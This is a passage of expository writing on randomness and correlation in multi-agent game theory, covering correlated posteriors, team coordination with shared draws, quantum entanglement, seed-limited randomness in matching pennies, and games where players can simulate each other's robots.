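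Full observability does not help, because the players move simultaneously and player 2's current action is not yet in the history when player 3 acts. If player 3 moved second, the rule "do the opposite of player 2" would reproduce the pair's behaviour exactly, but it would still not be outcome-equivalent to player 3's program. If player 2 were replaced with a program that always plays A, the original player 3 would still follow the coin and play A half the time, while the new rule would never play A.

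The error from ignoring the shared draw depends on how long the draw lasts. If the game redraws the types every round, the independent counterparts give the wrong joint probabilities every round. If it tosses the coin only once, the first round reveals the result, and a modeller who watches the real players predicts every later round correctly. But a modeller who simulates whole games with the counterparts still gets wrong results, because in half of those games both players choose the same first action and repeat it until the end.

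The equivalence does hold if we treat players 2 and 3 as one agent whose action is a pair. That agent plays (A, B) or (B, A) with probability 1/2 each after every history, and the earlier proof applies unchanged. The difficulty also disappears if everyone sees the coin before acting, because its result is then part of the history.

HBA normally keeps separate beliefs about each player and multiplies them. In this example, the sum posterior correctly learns that each player has each type half the time, so HBA gives probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations. This happens even though the types are deterministic and never overlap, the conditions under which the sum posterior learns independent types correctly. Suppose HBA can bet in each round that players 2 and 3 will match, winning 3 if they do and losing 1 if they don't. Its expected gain under these beliefs is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 =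 1 per round, but it actually loses 1 every round, and further play never corrects the belief.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's remedy is the correlated posterior, which keeps beliefs about combinations of types:

Pr(θ₂, θ₃ | H) ∝ P(θ₂, θ₃) × Σ π₂(Hₖ, aₖ, θ₂) π₃(Hₖ, bₖ, θ₃).

The sum runs over the rounds so far, and aₖ and bₖ are the actions of players 2 and 3 in round k. A combination gains weight only in rounds where both of its types fit what the players did. Suppose that players 2 and 3 chose A and B respectively in six of ten rounds, and B and A in the other four. With equal priors, the beliefs are as follows.

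| Types of players 2 and 3 | True probability | Sum posterior | Correlated posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| B, A | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The correlated posterior converges to the true distribution under the same conditions as the sum posterior, whether or not the types are correlated. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of players. With five other players and ten types each, the sum posterior tracks 50 numbers and the correlated posterior tracks 100,000. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that a program can save much of the computing time by calculating each type's action probabilities once and reusing them in all the combinations.

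### Teams that draw together

Agents can also share draws on purpose. If two teammates make the two picks in the left-or-right game, a coin they toss together before play lets them win half the time, while private coins guarantee them a win only a quarter of the time.

Carminati and colleagues make the link between teams and forgetful players exact by replacing each team with a single coordinator, who makes every member's decisions but knows only what that member knows at the time. Even if each member has perfect recall, the coordinator usually doesn't, because she no longer knows one member's cards when she decides for another. Her behaviour strategies correspond to members each making random draws in private, while her mixed strategies correspond to members jointly drawing one deterministic strategy for the whole team before the game and then each playing their own part. One can also turn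 any forgetful player into a team by giving each of her information sets to a different member.

Their example is a signalling game. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it only to player 1, who then announces a bit in public. Player 2 is her teammate and player 3 is their opponent, and both then guess the original bit. The team wins 1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

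If the teammates can only randomise privately, player 3 learns as much from the announcement as player 2 does. Let q be the probability that the bit is 1, given the announcement, and let r be the probability that player 2 guesses 1. The team wins with probability qr if player 3 guesses 0, and with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) if player 3 guesses 1. As in the left-or-right game, these cannot both exceed 1/4, so the team can guarantee no more than 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

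Now suppose the teammates toss a coin together before the game. On heads, player 1 announces the true bit, and on tails she announces the opposite, which player 2 reverses. Player 2 is always right, while player 3 learns nothing and is right half the time, so the team's expected payoff rises to 0. The coin works as a secret key, and the team needs a new toss for each round. If everybody learns the original bit after the first round of a repeated game, player 3 can work out the result of the toss by comparing that bit with the announcement.

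Sharing a coin often gains much less than in these examples. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) measures the "price of uncorrelation", the ratio of what a team can guarantee with shared draws to what it can guarantee without them. This ratio is 2 in the left-or-right game. In random three-player games, it settled at about 1.15 as the games grew. But in one family of games modelled on competition between firms, the benefit of sharing seemed to grow with the number of actions.

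Carminati and colleagues compute the best strategies for teams that can make a shared random draw before play but cannot communicate afterwards. For two players colluding at poker, we can imagine a coordinator who sees the bets but none of the cards. On a teammate's turn, the coordinator gives an instruction for every card she might hold, such as "raise with a king, otherwise fold". She follows the instruction for her card, and the coordinator then rules out the cards that would have led to a different action. Teammates cannot receive these instructions during a real game, so the team randomly draws a complete strategy for the coordinator beforehand, and each member uses it to work out the instructions alone.

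They compared this with column generation, an older method that builds the mixture one deterministic team strategy at a time. For a three-player version of Leduc hold'em with about 99,000 positions, their method took 21 seconds, including set-up, and column generation took 28 minutes. For a dice game with about 524,000 positions, their method took two and a half minutes and column generation took more than three hours. In a small poker game with twelve card ranks, the coordinator must track so many combinations of hands that their method ran out of memory, while column generation finished in under two seconds. Finding the team's best strategy is NP-complete even against a single opponent, whether draws are shared or private.

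### Quantum correlations

Agents who cannot communicate can also share entangled particles, whose measurement results may be correlated in ways that shared randomness cannot reproduce. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) compares the joint policies that are possible with different resources. Private draws allow the fewest, shared randomness allows more, and entanglement allows more still, though not every joint policy that avoids passing information between the agents. Communication allows every joint policy.

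The best-known example is a game for two players in separate rooms. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit. Their answers must agree, unless both received a 1, in which case the answers must differ. Any pair of deterministic strategies fails in at least one of the four cases, because answers that agree in the other three must also agree when both players receive a 1. A shared coin only selects among such pairs, so it cannot raise the chance of winning above 3/4. *Quantum Coordination and Nonlocal Games* (2026) emphasises that this kind of bound holds even with unlimited shared randomness. If the players share two entangled particles and each measures one in a way that depends on her bit, they can win about 85 per cent of the time.

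The policy of these entangled players is therefore not a mixture over pairs of deterministic strategies. Each player's answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other received, so no information passes between the rooms. Entanglement helps only because the players have different information. When all agents have seen the same history, a shared draw that selects one action for each can produce any joint distribution without entanglement.

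Gardiner and colleagues trained agents to choose their own quantum measurements by trial and error. The agents recovered the known best strategies in several one-round games. They also learned to outperform strategies that use shared randomness in a problem with many steps, where several routers send jobs to servers without communicating.

*Quantum Coordination without Conditioning under Restricted Information* (Khan, 2026) makes a weaker comparison. In its example, one agent outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later agent must output the opposite without knowing the first agent's output. Independent rules cannot achieve this, but Khan shows that measurements on a shared quantum state can, even without entanglement. Khan acknowledges that the state only encodes ordinary shared randomness, so two slips of paper recording the same coin toss would work equally well. Agents prepare the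 state in advance, so it cannot make their later actions depend on events they did not see.

### A plan that an opponent can read

In matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each show heads or tails at the same time. The opponent wins 1 from the agent if the pennies match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent tosses a fair coin in every round, its expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does.

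If the opponent sees only the history, the agent does equally well whether it tosses each coin when it acts or tosses them all before play and writes the results in a list. But if the opponent reads the list, he matches every penny and wins 100 in a game of 100 rounds. If he reads only ten entries, he wins 10 on average. An agent that tosses each coin when it acts has no list to read, so an opponent who knows its entire program, including that it plays heads with probability 1/2, still wins 0 on average.

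Most programs take their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, so anyone who knows the program and can read the seed can calculate every later move. Choosing the seed then amounts to drawing a plan in advance, even if the program calls the generator only when it needs to act.

An opponent can exploit a short seed without reading it. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, consider an opponent who knows the program, sees the history and has unlimited computing power. He lists all possible seeds, rules out those that do not fit the moves so far, and plays the move that would beat the majority of the rest. In every round, his expected winnings plus the number of bits he expects to learn about the seed come to at least 1. He can learn at most 32 bits about a 32-bit seed, so his expected winnings over 1,000 rounds are at least 968.

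The same argument shows how much randomness an equilibrium of the repeated game needs. Budinich and Fortnow prove that n(1 − γ) random bits per player are necessary and sufficient for an approximate equilibrium over n rounds, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by switching strategy. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that a large class of games, including two-player zero-sum games, also requires a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds. It also describes games that have no equilibrium in deterministic strategies when played once, but need only a fixed number of random bits when repeated for any number of rounds.

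Short seeds are much safer against opponents with limited computing power. A computer can search all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, but not all 256-bit seeds. Budinich and Fortnow show that when all players must run in polynomial time, approximate equilibria with far fewer random bits than rounds exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. A short seed protects the agent only while it stays secret.

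### Simulating another player

In matching pennies, the agent loses when the opponent can predict it, but in other games an agent may want others to predict it so that they will trust it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before choosing an action. In their model, the simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the results of any random draws.

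*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) compares pure-strategy simulation with a weaker form, mixed-strategy simulation. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it. With pure-strategy simulation she learns which action the robot will take, while with mixed-strategy simulation she learns only the probability of each action. In both cases, she then picks her best response.

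Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot draws its move at random when it plays. Pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every time, while mixed-strategy simulation is useless to her. Now suppose Bob draws the move at random himself and sends a robot that can play only that move. Both kinds of simulation then reveal the move. Alice cannot tell the two arrangements apart without simulating, but if she can analyse the robot, it matters whether the random draw happens before or after her analysis.

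Alice can predict the robot's action by simulating it if she has a copy of its program and seed. If the robot instead takes its randomness from a physical source, she can learn only the probabilities.

#### Trust with and without a readable draw

The 2025 paper's main example is an investment. Alice can trust Bob's robot with $100,000 or walk out, in which case neither of them gains anything. If she trusts it and it cooperates, they each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Without simulation, Bob gains more if his robot defects, so Alice walks out.

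With pure-strategy simulation at a cost of $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Alice and Bob usually cooperate. Bob sends a defecting robot 2 per cent of the time, so Alice's average loss from trusting blindly equals the cost of simulating. Alice simulates 80 per cent of the time, just enough that Bob gains nothing by defecting more often. On average she gains $17,600 and he gains $20,000. If simulation became cheaper, Bob would defect less often, but Alice would still simulate 80 per cent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that, under minor technical conditions, sufficiently cheap simulation of this kind creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in every game where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation.

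Mixed-strategy simulation does not help in this game. If Bob's robot always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice will still trust it after seeing the probabilities. He can keep lowering the probability to 5/6, or about 83 per cent, where her expected gain from trusting is zero. She then cannot recover the $2,000 she would spend on simulating, so she has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

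Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to every game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting, provided that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players. Bob can then design a robot that responds harshly to every move except the one he wants from Alice, and reduces her gain from that move to what she could guarantee herself anyway. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a given game, so they look for particular kinds of games where it does.

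#### When knowing the probabilities is enough

Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust yields $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, but costs her $25,000, which goes to Bob, if it defects. The robot cannot tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially. If it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice will prefer partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to let the rate fall lower. At that rate, Alice still gains about $5,900 on average from trusting fully, enough to pay for the simulation.

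There is then an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the safer option. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200. This equilibrium exists because the safer option has a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss (10 to 25) than full trust (20 to 100). Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version, which also requires Bob's payoff from full trust and cooperation to be high enough.

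Simulation can also help players who must agree on a project before the question of trust arises. If Alice and Bob pick different projects, the deal fails, and if they pick the same one, they face a trust problem like the one above. Without simulation, they both opt out. With it, Bob can randomise between two robots, usually sending one that picks Alice's favourite project and occasionally one that picks his own. This makes it worthwhile for Alice to simulate the robot. The proof requires that they have different favourites and that Bob does badly enough if Alice walks away from the chosen project.

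Cooperation sometimes depends on a random draw staying hidden. In an example from the 2023 paper, Bob can join Alice's start-up and protect his profits with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and Alice goes to prison if she guesses wrong, so she doesn't try. If she could easily simulate Bob's pure strategy, she would learn the password, and Bob would refuse to join. Mixed-strategy simulation would show her only the probabilities, so the password would stay safe as long as it is generated after she simulates. The 2025 paper uses this idea to construct games in which mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off and pure-strategy simulation does not.
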